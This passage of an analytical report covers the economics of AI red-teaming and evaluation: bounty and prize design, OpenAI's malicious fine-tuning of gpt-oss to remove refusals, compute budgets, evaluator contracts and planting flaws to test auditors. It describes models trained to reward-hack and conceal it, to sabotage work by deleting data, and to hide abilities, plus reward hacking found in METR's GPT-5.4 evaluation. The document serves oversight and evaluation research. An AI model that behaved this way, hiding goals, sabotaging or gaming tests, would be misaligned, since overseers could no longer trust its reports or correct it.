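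Inviting more people can even reduce the chance that someone finds a flaw. Suppose every search costs almost exactly $1,000 and has a 20% chance of finding an existing flaw, and the prize is $10,000. If the payer invites eight people, each can expect to win $1,040 on average even when all eight search, so they all do, and the chance that someone finds the flaw is 83%. If the payer invites a huge crowd, about eight people search on average, but none of them knows how many others will. Sometimes too few search, and the chance that someone finds the flaw falls to about 80%.

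Gersbach and colleagues also show that a single prize gives the best chance of success in a search for one hidden object, although a payer that counts the cost of the prize may prefer another arrangement. An organiser that wants to find many different flaws has more reason to divide the money.

### A bounty that nobody may win

Unlike a leaderboard prize, a bounty for a universal jailbreak goes unpaid if no such jailbreak exists. If entrants think there is a 20% chance that a qualifying flaw exists, they expect a $10,000 bounty to pay out only $2,000 on average. In the contest model, two entrants would then supply 500 units of effort each instead of 2,500, and ten would supply 180 each instead of 900.

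The uncertain bounty also attracts fewer entrants. If applying and setting up costs each person $50, a guaranteed $10,000 prize can attract 14 people before their expected profits fall below $50, while the bounty can attract only six. The reward for rare flaws has to be very large, like the $2.5 million bonus in the constructed audit.

### ZEW's proposal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with adversarial attacks, but it left the details to later codes and standards. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, suggested a design in April 2024 for ZEW, a German economic research institute. They separate four roles:

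- The developer supplies the model and pays for the testing.
- An independent organiser recruits the testers and provides the technical system.
- Red-teamers submit inputs that produce unwanted behaviour.
- Validators check that each input falls within the agreed use of the model, decide whether the output is unwanted and rate how serious it is.

Red-teamers earn larger rewards for flaws that are more harmful and more novel. Rehse and colleagues want to measure how hard it is to make a model misbehave, since no test can prove that it never will. That is a sensible aim for models like those in the 2025 challenge, all of which eventually failed.

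They suggest measuring difficulty by the red-teamers' skill and the money spent. In the contest model, money is a good measure only when there are many similar entrants. Ten such entrants together put in effort worth 90% of the prize, compared with 50% for two. If most entrants in the 2025 challenge worked largely for enjoyment, its prize pool would greatly understate their effort.

The 2025 challenge already divided some of these roles. Gray Swan ran it, and government experts heard appeals. In the standing bounties, the developer chooses the participants, judges their work and sets the reward.

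### Duplicates and the cost of checking

The 22 models and 44 scenarios make at most 968 combinations, so there were on average at least 64 successes per combination. Many attacks also worked on several models with little change. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes building a test set from the results by applying a stricter AI judge and keeping up to five attacks per combination, which left 4,700 attacks.

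In its bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic rewards only the first report of a flaw and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. The second rule is harder to apply to a model's behaviour, because two attacks may have a common cause that nobody can identify. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* recommends a fixed reward for each kind of unwanted output, such as $250 for getting a model to produce an image containing blood, because there may be many ways to obtain the same output.

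ZEW's extra pay for novelty should reduce copying, but people can still work on the same flaw without knowing it. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of success. A lone red-teamer needs a reward of $2,000 to break even. If ten people search and only the first to report is paid, each has about a 10% chance of the money and needs a reward of about $10,000. The payer's chance of learning about the flaw rises from 50% to 99.9%, but the reward is five times as large. The larger reward is worth paying for a catastrophic flaw but not for a minor one.

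Reviewing the reports also takes work. Oyama and colleagues note that the queue at the platform Bugcrowd grew by 334% in three weeks, and that the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Platforms have introduced deposits, submission limits and requirements for working demonstrations.

Oyama and colleagues analyse such rules in a two-stage Stackelberg game in which researchers and attackers race to find the same flaws. The costs of the company that offers the rewards are

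damage from attacks + rewards + *β* × researchers' total effort,

where *β* is the burden of checking reports per unit of effort. A deposit discourages researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In the main simulation, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking was free, the company's costs rose by 9%. As checking became more expensive, the loss shrank and eventually turned into a gain.

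These results apply to a company that leaves its rewards unchanged. A company that adjusted its rewards could reduce the number of reports that way, and in the simulations it never gained from the extra rules. Strict rules are also most likely to hurt companies for which a successful attack would be very costly. An organiser following ZEW's design should therefore hesitate to require deposits when looking for catastrophic flaws, unless its validators are badly overloaded.

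### Disputes over severity

Paying by harm requires validators to agree on how harmful a jailbreak is. When Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, it said no agreed framework existed. In its draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they could turn it into an attack and how easily they could discover it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing the scale with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

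A jailbreak's score depends on the date of assessment. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A payer could therefore save money by grading reports late, unless the rules set the assessment date.

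The developer may also disagree with the red-teamer about what happened. In June 2026, a researcher said they had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only general, public information, Kovacs reported for *SecurityWeek*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim about its own product. Independent validators would remove this conflict of interest, though they would still need a scale that both sides accepted before testing began.

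### Slow and unfashionable risks

Red-teamers will favour flaws they can find and demonstrate quickly. Suppose someone can spend two days on a familiar type of attack for a 50% chance of $500, or $125 a day on average. Another danger takes 40 days to investigate, with a 10% chance of success. The reward for finding it would have to be $50,000 to match that daily average, and a cautious person would want more because of the risk.

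Existing schemes do little to correct this. The 2025 challenge lasted a month and gave prizes for speed, while HackerOne's AI red-teaming projects last 15 or 30 days. Harm that builds up over months of use would be hard to demonstrate in either.

ZEW's design could pay enough for slow work, but only if the validators recognised the harm. Its bonus for novel behaviour gives people some reason to look beyond familiar dangers. However, the organiser defines the setting in which the model will be used, and findings outside it earn nothing. A flat fee may suit these risks better.

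### What the developer knows about remaining flaws

Rehse and colleagues argue that making developers pay the rewards would encourage them to test their models first, because they would then owe fewer rewards. But as flaws become rarer, red-teamers need larger rewards to keep searching. HackerOne recommends at least $3,000 to $5,000 for a critical flaw in an ordinary AI system, and $7,000 to $10,000 if the system has already been thoroughly tested or is difficult to test. If testing first halves the number of findings and the organiser doubles the reward for each, the developer saves nothing on rewards.

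The developer also knows more than the red-teamers about what they are likely to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), a model of bug bounties, avoids this problem by assuming that neither side knows about the flaws in advance. That assumption does not fit a developer that has spent months testing its own AI model.

Suppose a search costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw if one exists, and the reward is $20,000. A red-teamer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a flaw expects to break even. If the developer's own tests show that the chance is only 5%, the red-teamer will lose $900 on average. Red-teamers who lose money this way may avoid later contests, including those for models with many flaws.

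Potential entrants can't be sure from the size of the reward how hard flaws are to find. OpenAI may have doubled its bounty because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it had become more worried about them. The organiser could help by publishing the developer's earlier test results before people decide whether to enter, or by paying a modest fee for searches it can verify.

A developer that knows its model has many flaws would prefer low rewards and a narrow definition of unwanted behaviour, because it pays for every finding. ZEW's organiser is supposed to be independent, but the developer commissions it, so organisers that set generous terms may lose business to less generous ones.

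## The gpt-oss review and compute that cannot be shared out

Red-teaming competitions can take thousands of entrants because each entrant can attack a model separately, but other tests need one large experiment. OpenAI needed a test of this kind when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so OpenAI had to find out how dangerous retraining could make its models.

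Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. They assume an attacker with expert staff, strong infrastructure and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They call the method malicious fine-tuning. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of answer its trainers want.

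To remove refusals, OpenAI's researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They also trained one version on biology and web browsing, and another on 264 hacking challenges. The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four tests and lower on the other three. The extra training barely improved hacking performance. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" capability level, and OpenAI released the models.

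### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. METR also lists transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini.

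According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of how well models find errors in laboratory procedures.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Train the model on tasks closer to ProtocolQA | Added procedures with deliberate errors |
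| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Added a similar test based on unpublished procedures |
| State what resources a weaker attacker would have | Clarified the assumptions |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported refusals separately |
| Generate several attempts and keep the best, in every evaluation | Declined, after trying it in part and expecting little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the risk criteria | Declined, because it gave a unique safety signal |
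| Measure how far open models could fill in where closed ones refuse | Declined, because closed models rarely refused these tests |

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had ruled out any that it could not carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the models was a good idea. METR recommended clear criteria for "High" capability, and OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain why its table lists eight recommendations as implemented while OpenAI counted nine. A contract that paid reviewers for each recommendation adopted would need to define in advance what counts as adopted.

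The gpt-oss reviewers had to judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make its own models dangerous, whereas in the constructed audit the hidden effort was the evaluator's. OpenAI wanted to release the models, and a half-hearted attempt would have made them look safer. The reviewers could suggest stronger methods, but they could not find out what another team would have achieved with the same budget.

Wallace and colleagues report several methods that failed. In the hacking tests, none of their additional techniques raised the score by more than four percentage points. They also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better.

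Outsiders could still do some of the work. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on the fine-tuned model after OpenAI had trained it. An evaluator without a large computing budget can therefore test the result of a compute-heavy experiment, although it still depends on the developer to have run the experiment properly.

### Set-up, overlap and thresholds

The computing platform could divide its matrix into interchangeable rows and use coded redundancy to make up for a missing worker. Evaluation work can be hard to divide for at least three reasons: set-up costs, overlap and thresholds.

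Every new team has to learn the system, arrange secure access and build its tools. Suppose a payer buys 100 days of work and set-up takes each team 15 days. One team has 85 productive days. Five teams have 20 days each, of which only five are productive, for a total of 25. With *D* days in all, *n* teams and *s* days of set-up per team, the number of productive days is

*D* − *ns*.

The payer has to buy 160 days to get 85 productive days from five teams. This may be worthwhile before a release, because the five teams can finish in 32 days instead of 100. The computing platform model has no such fixed overhead, because even a worker's start-up time shrinks with the size of its piece of the work.

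Overlap matters even when set-up is free. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

If all five auditors use the same method, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 30%. If three use the same method and the other two each use their own, the payer has bought three independent searches, with a 66% chance that at least one succeeds.

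If the payer rewards every report, it cannot tell from its average bill whether the evaluators work independently. Five evaluators who each have a 30% chance of finding the flaw send in an average of 1.5 reports in total either way.

Shared tools can shorten set-up but also make teams' work overlap more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a standard system for testing AI agents that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. If shared tools reduced set-up from 15 days to three, five teams would have 85 productive days between them, as many as one team had with the longer set-up. But if they also led all five teams to run the same tests, the payer would gain little from hiring more than one.

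Some experiments yield nothing below a minimum size. Suppose a useful attempt at malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million. A payer with $2 million can fund two attempts, but if it splits the money equally among four evaluators, none can afford one. Only part of the work has such a minimum. Removing refusals evidently does not take a major AI company, since others have published versions of many open models that no longer refuse requests.

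The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a cyberattack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A payer with 100 million tokens could fund three attempts of at least that size. If it instead gave ten evaluators 10 million each, all ten would probably report that the model could not complete the attack. Readers could mistake their agreement for strong evidence of safety when it only showed that the budgets were too small.

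### Repeated attempts do divide

Many automated tests are much easier to share out. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. The attempts are independent, so 367 machines could make one each. Success is also easy to check, because solving a challenge reveals a secret string of text.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. They tested six models and counted the ten runs as a success if any one succeeded. The scores below are averages at the largest budget tested.

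| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

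Ten runs did better than one on every benchmark, but only once each run was long enough to make progress. On the last three benchmarks, reaching that length took almost the whole budget. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten runs than with one, though that result comes from only 12 problems. The counting method also assumes that someone can recognise the one correct answer among ten.

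Larger token budgets also raise scores, but by very different amounts. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath. Going from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

Results on hacking tests depend strongly on how many tokens the model can use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI measured gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do, even when working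 carefully.

Many organisations can afford these budgets. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI's hacking suite uses five runs on each of 71 tasks, which would cost about $3,550 per model at that average.

Other large evaluations cost similar amounts. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over an expensive software benchmark costs more than $2,200 with the highest-priced model it lists. A development team may repeat such a pass dozens of times, but the total is still far below the seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study.

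For tests like these, a payer can hire several evaluators, give each enough tokens for complete runs and add up the results. The two-stage contract fits this part of evaluation fairly well.

### Equal compute, different instructions

Two evaluators can spend the same amount of compute and still run very different tests. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much red-teamers' instructions matter. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words.

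They then ran an experiment with an automated attacker. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the responses, and 20,812 of them were usable.

| Instructions | Successful attacks |
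|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

More precise instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks worked when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but 5.3% worked when they also named a specific harm, such as making the poison ricin. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the explicit request triggered the model's safeguards.

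The evidence is stronger for the level of detail than for examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues varied the level of detail themselves, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so something else in those originals may have caused the difference. The main patterns appeared again when they used a stronger model as the attacker and as a target.

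If examples were the cause, including them in an evaluator's instructions would save a lot of compute. An evaluator given examples would get 217 successes from 1,000 attacks, while one without them would need about 1,500 attacks to get as many.

### What a compute log can verify

A reliable log of computing use can verify how many tokens an evaluator used, when and on which model, but not whether the evaluator wrote good instructions, chose relevant tests or read the results.

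Runs that use more compute don't reliably get better results. Kapoor and Stroebl found that making models reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their runs. On a defensive security benchmark in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the highest-scoring agent used about a tenth as many tokens as some of the others.

A log also doesn't record careful checking done after the runs finish. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a fault in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours, although the model's token use was the same.

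Paying by the token can reward poor work. Suppose each attack uses $10 worth of tokens and the payer gives the evaluator $12 for it. An evaluator that needs 1,500 attacks to get 217 successes makes a $3,000 profit. One that needs only 1,000 attacks for the same result makes $2,000, and it also has to pay its staff for the time they spent writing better instructions.

The payer can stop evaluators from profiting from wasted tokens by reimbursing tokens at cost. This makes longer searches cheaper for them but gives no extra reward for care. The same is true of credits that they can spend only on the test.

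### When the evaluator also chooses the model

An evaluator may use its own AI models to write attacks or judge responses, and the payer may not see which ones. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) analyse a contract in which the hired party secretly chooses a model and a number of tokens. The payer sees only the quality of the result and pays a fixed share of the result's value.

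They describe quality with a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. If the hired party uses *x* tokens per question, the percentage of correct answers is

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *b*)</sup>)

when *x* is at least *b*, and zero otherwise. *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, *k* is how quickly it gets there, and *b* is the minimum number of tokens it needs to produce any correct answers.

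If each percentage point is worth 1 to the payer, the hired party's share is *α* and each token costs *c*, the hired party earns

*αq*(*x*) − *cx*.

It adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns. If working is worthwhile at all, this gives

*x* = *b* + (1/*k*) ln(*αMk*/*c*).

A larger share therefore leads the hired party to buy more tokens, and can also lead it to change models. The *switching threshold* is the share at which a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one are equally profitable. The hired party uses the cheap model below this share and the stronger one above it, where the improvement in quality is worth the higher price.

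Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to six small models on MATH, which contains mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains questions from many subjects. They then had a learning algorithm choose models and token budgets without access to the curves, and compared the predicted threshold with the share at which the algorithm switched.

| Test and models | Highest accuracy | Minimum tokens | Price ratio | Predicted threshold | Learned threshold |
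|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: Llama 1B and 3B | 50%, 82% | 134, 177 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| MATH: DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 75%, 92% | 982, 1,009 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| MATH: Gemma E2B and E4B | 84%, 85% | 430, 382 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro: Llama 1B and 3B | 22%, 40% | 162, 164 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro: DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 24%, 41% | 479, 440 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro: Gemma E2B and E4B | 59%, 68% | 422, 413 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

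The learned thresholds are close to the predicted ones. However, Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the prices to produce a switch, so the results do not show how often one would happen at market prices. In one pairing on MATH, the hired party should use the cheaper model at any share, and the algorithm learned to do so.

The minimum token counts are also thresholds. On the fitted curve, the larger DeepSeek model gets 87% of MATH problems right with 5,000 tokens per problem. Five separate runs of 1,000 tokens would get none right, because each would fall short of the 1,009-token minimum.

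The first row of the table also shows how misleading a token count can be. At the predicted threshold, the formulas give the following results for the two Llama models:

| | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 695 | 590 |
| Cost of tokens | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Accuracy | 47% | 70% |
| Hired party's profit | 14 | 14 |
| Payer's gain | 30 | 45 |

When the hired party switches to the stronger model, accuracy rises by 23 percentage points while token use falls by 15%. A payer that saw only the token count would think the better work had taken less effort. If the payer paid a flat rate per token, the hired party would choose the cheaper model and run it for as long as possible.

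The payer's best offer in this example is a share of about 37%, just enough to cause the switch. If it offered 14% and accepted the cheaper model, it would gain only 37.

This contract works because the payer can check the answers. MATH and MMLU-Pro have answer keys, and Sreenivas and Larson's main model assumes that checking costs nothing. A payer that receives a report of no serious flaws has no answer key, so it cannot pay in proportion to the report's quality. The payer could still require the evaluator to name its models and run them on a system the payer can inspect.

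### What OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which came out in May, recommends that evaluators of AI agents publish details of their tools and budgets, subject to security and confidentiality. Much of the list concerns the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores information and retries failed steps. OpenAI asks for:

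- the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its harness and any safeguards
- the number of turns, tokens and attempts
- the time taken and the cost of running the model
- the expected cost of each success, where this makes sense
- the methods used to draw out the model's abilities
- the checks for reward hacking, refusals, leaked test answers and deliberate underperformance

The harness can matter as much as the budget. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier steps instead of losing them. An evaluator with a poorer harness could use as many tokens and still get a lower score. OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This sets a minimum standard but may also make evaluators' tests more alike.

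The average cost per success helps readers judge how serious a low success rate is. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI also says that if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, evaluators should present the result as a lower bound.

The list would let a payer compare the resources evaluators used and how they used them. The required checks also give a payer some evidence of care, since an evaluator has to explain how it looked for false successes. But the budget items cover only the machine's work, not the hours people spent designing the tests or reading the transcripts.

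## Checking the auditor with second audits and planted flaws

A payer can get better evidence of care than a compute log by hiding a flaw to see whether the evaluator finds it, inspecting some of the evaluator's work, or comparing the evaluator's verdict with another auditor's.

### Hiding a flaw for the evaluator to find

In the constructed audit with the free scan, diligent work costs $100,000 but takes a bonus of about $3.33 million to motivate, because a diligent evaluator earns the bonus in only 4% of audits and one that relies on the scan earns it in 1%.

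Now suppose the payer plants a flaw in every model it sends out and pays for finding that flaw. The chances of earning the bonus rise to 80% and 20%, the shares of existing flaws that a diligent search and the scan find. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the bonus falls to $100,000/0.6, or about $167,000. Expected pay stays the same, because the evaluator collects a bonus one-twentieth the size 20 times as often:

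4% × $3.33 million = 80% × $167,000 = $133,000.

If a diligent evaluator earns the bonus with probability *p* and the scan earns it with probability *s*, the expected pay is

$100,000 × *p*/(*p* − *s*).

Planting flaws multiplies *p* and *s* by the same number, which cancels out, so the payer still gives up a rent of $33,000. But a diligent evaluator now goes unpaid in one audit in five instead of 24 in 25, so a small organisation could survive the missed payments.

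To remove the rent, the payer has to plant flaws that the scan can't find. Of every 80 flaws the scan misses, a diligent search finds 60, or 75%.

| | No plant | Any plant | Plant the scan misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent evaluator earns the bonus | 4% | 80% | 75% |
| Scan alone earns the bonus | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Bonus | $3.33 million | $167,000 | $133,000 |
| Expected pay | $133,000 | $133,000 | $100,000 |

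Planting flaws also makes a null result more informative. Suppose the payer thinks the evaluator is equally likely to have worked diligently or just run the scan. If the evaluator finds an ordinary plant, the payer should be 80% sure that the evaluator worked diligently. If the evaluator finds the plant and reports nothing else, the chance that the model has a real flaw is about 1.7%, compared with about 3.5% if the evaluator misses the plant and reports nothing.

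The payer still has to reward real flaws and keep the number of planted flaws secret. Otherwise the evaluator would stop searching once it had found the planted ones.

### Exercises with planted behaviour

Anthropic showed in 2025 that a developer can plant a flaw that auditors have to work to find. Its researchers trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the aim investigated the model, and three found it.

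The exercise does little to help a payer set a bonus, because three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. More attempts are hard to arrange. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are too scarce for statistically meaningful results.

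Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it in 42%. The agents' success depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and on a search of the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another exercise, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones hiding their abilities. An evaluator without deeper access may miss a planted flaw however hard it works, so the payer has to set the bonus according to the access the evaluator actually gets.

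A later exercise included something close to the free scan. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

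The automated agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when combining thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The test was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, but harder because the two harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released model.

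### When a plant gives the wrong answer

An auditor's chance of finding a planted flaw depends on how it was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of one open-weight model. They combined two methods of planting with two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator then studied each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

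The investigator's success rate, averaged over its different tools, was 51% for the easiest combination of methods and 22% for the hardest. If these were a diligent evaluator's rates and an idle one found nothing, a search costing $100,000 would need a bonus of about $195,000 for an easy planted flaw and about $450,000 for a hard one. A payer that set its bonus using easy flaws and then planted hard ones would offer less than half the bonus needed.

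Some planted flaws may not work at all. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from the AuditBench collection. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed. If plants in the constructed audit failed at the same rate without the payer knowing, the bonus would have to rise from $167,000 to about $310,000 to keep diligence worthwhile. The payer should therefore test each plant before using it.

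A planted flaw also has to resemble a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings. Flaws that arise in ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could learn to spot signs of planting and neglect everything else.

Even a perfect plant tests only for a kind of flaw the payer already knows about. If evaluators learn that payers usually plant flattery or sabotage, they will spend their time looking for those, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured work predicts.

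Planting a flaw also takes some preparation. Sheshadri and colleagues used either 6,000 sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents for each behaviour. With a closed model, the developer usually has to do the training itself, and a developer that wants its evaluator to look diligent could tell the evaluator what was planted.

### Inspecting only some of the work

The payer can instead hire someone to examine what the evaluator did. To save money, it can check a cheap signal first and pay for a closer inspection only when the signal justifies it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for a customer whose AI provider might secretly use a cheaper model than it should.

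The customer commits in advance to which signals will lead to an inspection, what it pays if there is no inspection, and what it pays for each inspection result. Once the inspection rule is fixed, a linear program finds the cheapest payments. Choosing the rule is the hard part, because with 15 possible signals there are 32,768 sets the customer could decide to inspect.

Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract is easier to find in two cases, both of which assume that better work makes better signals and results more likely. If the provider has only three models, some optimal contract inspects at most three signals, which leaves 576 rules to try. If the inspection result is independent of the first signal for any given model, and the customer wants the most expensive model, the customer needs to pay for only one signal and one result. Outside these cases, even approximating the best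 contract within a fixed factor can be computationally intractable.

They tried the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with answers from many models. The provider could use any of three OpenAI models. The free signal was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. Each inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer and cost 30 cents. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2 to the customer.

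Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for any long answer without inspecting it. The customer inspected every short answer and paid 47 cents if the judge preferred it to the reference. The provider's most expensive model wrote short answers 11% of the time, so inspections cost about 3 cents per answer on average instead of 30. The customer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that did not adapt to the signal. The provider received about 5 cents for an answer that cost it half a cent, so most of its pay was rent.

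The second experiment used SWE-Bench, in which models repair faults in real software. The first signal was the result of two tests, and an inspection ran eight more. When inspections were cheap, the best contract called for inspecting models that passed both tests. When they cost more, it called for inspecting only models that failed both, and when they cost more still, it called for none. Inspecting failures costs little if the provider does what the customer wants, because a good model seldom fails both tests. Among the combinations tried, three initial tests and an inspection of 17 more worked best.

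Inspection can also use up everything the customer would have gained. Suppose careful work costs $100,000 and is worth $200,000, the first signal is uninformative, and the only useful inspection costs another $100,000. The customer then gains nothing from hiring an auditor, even though the work is worth twice its cost.

### Random inspections

*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) considers a payer that can inspect the worker's actions directly. The payer can withhold payment from a worker it catches, but it can't pay extra because an inspection took place.

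In their example, success is worth 1 to the payer. A worker who makes no effort succeeds 10% of the time. Partial effort costs the worker 0.1 and succeeds half the time, while full effort costs 0.35 and always succeeds. Checking whether the worker made the full effort costs 0.1.

| Inspections | Payment for success | Payer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| One time in three | 0.375 | 0.59 |

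Ezra and colleagues give a gain of 0.61 for random inspection, based on paying 0.35 and inspecting three times in seven. However, the worker would idle under those terms, since idling earns 0.02 on average and full effort earns nothing. The terms in the last row avoid this, and random inspection is still better than inspecting every time.

The same approach lets the payer in the constructed audit reward diligent searches that find nothing. As before, the evaluator's log looks busy after 90% of diligent searches and 30% of scans, and the payer pays only when it looks busy. Suppose an inspector can now establish for $50,000 whether the evaluator searched diligently, and the payer withholds the fee if the evaluator did not.

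| Busy logs inspected | Fee | Expected pay | Expected cost of inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $167,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| All | $111,000 | $100,000 | $45,000 | $145,000 |
| 58% | $129,000 | $116,000 | $26,000 | $142,000 |

Inspecting about 58% of busy logs is cheapest. The savings are small, and if an inspection costs more than about $83,000, the payer does better to trust the log and pay the higher fee.

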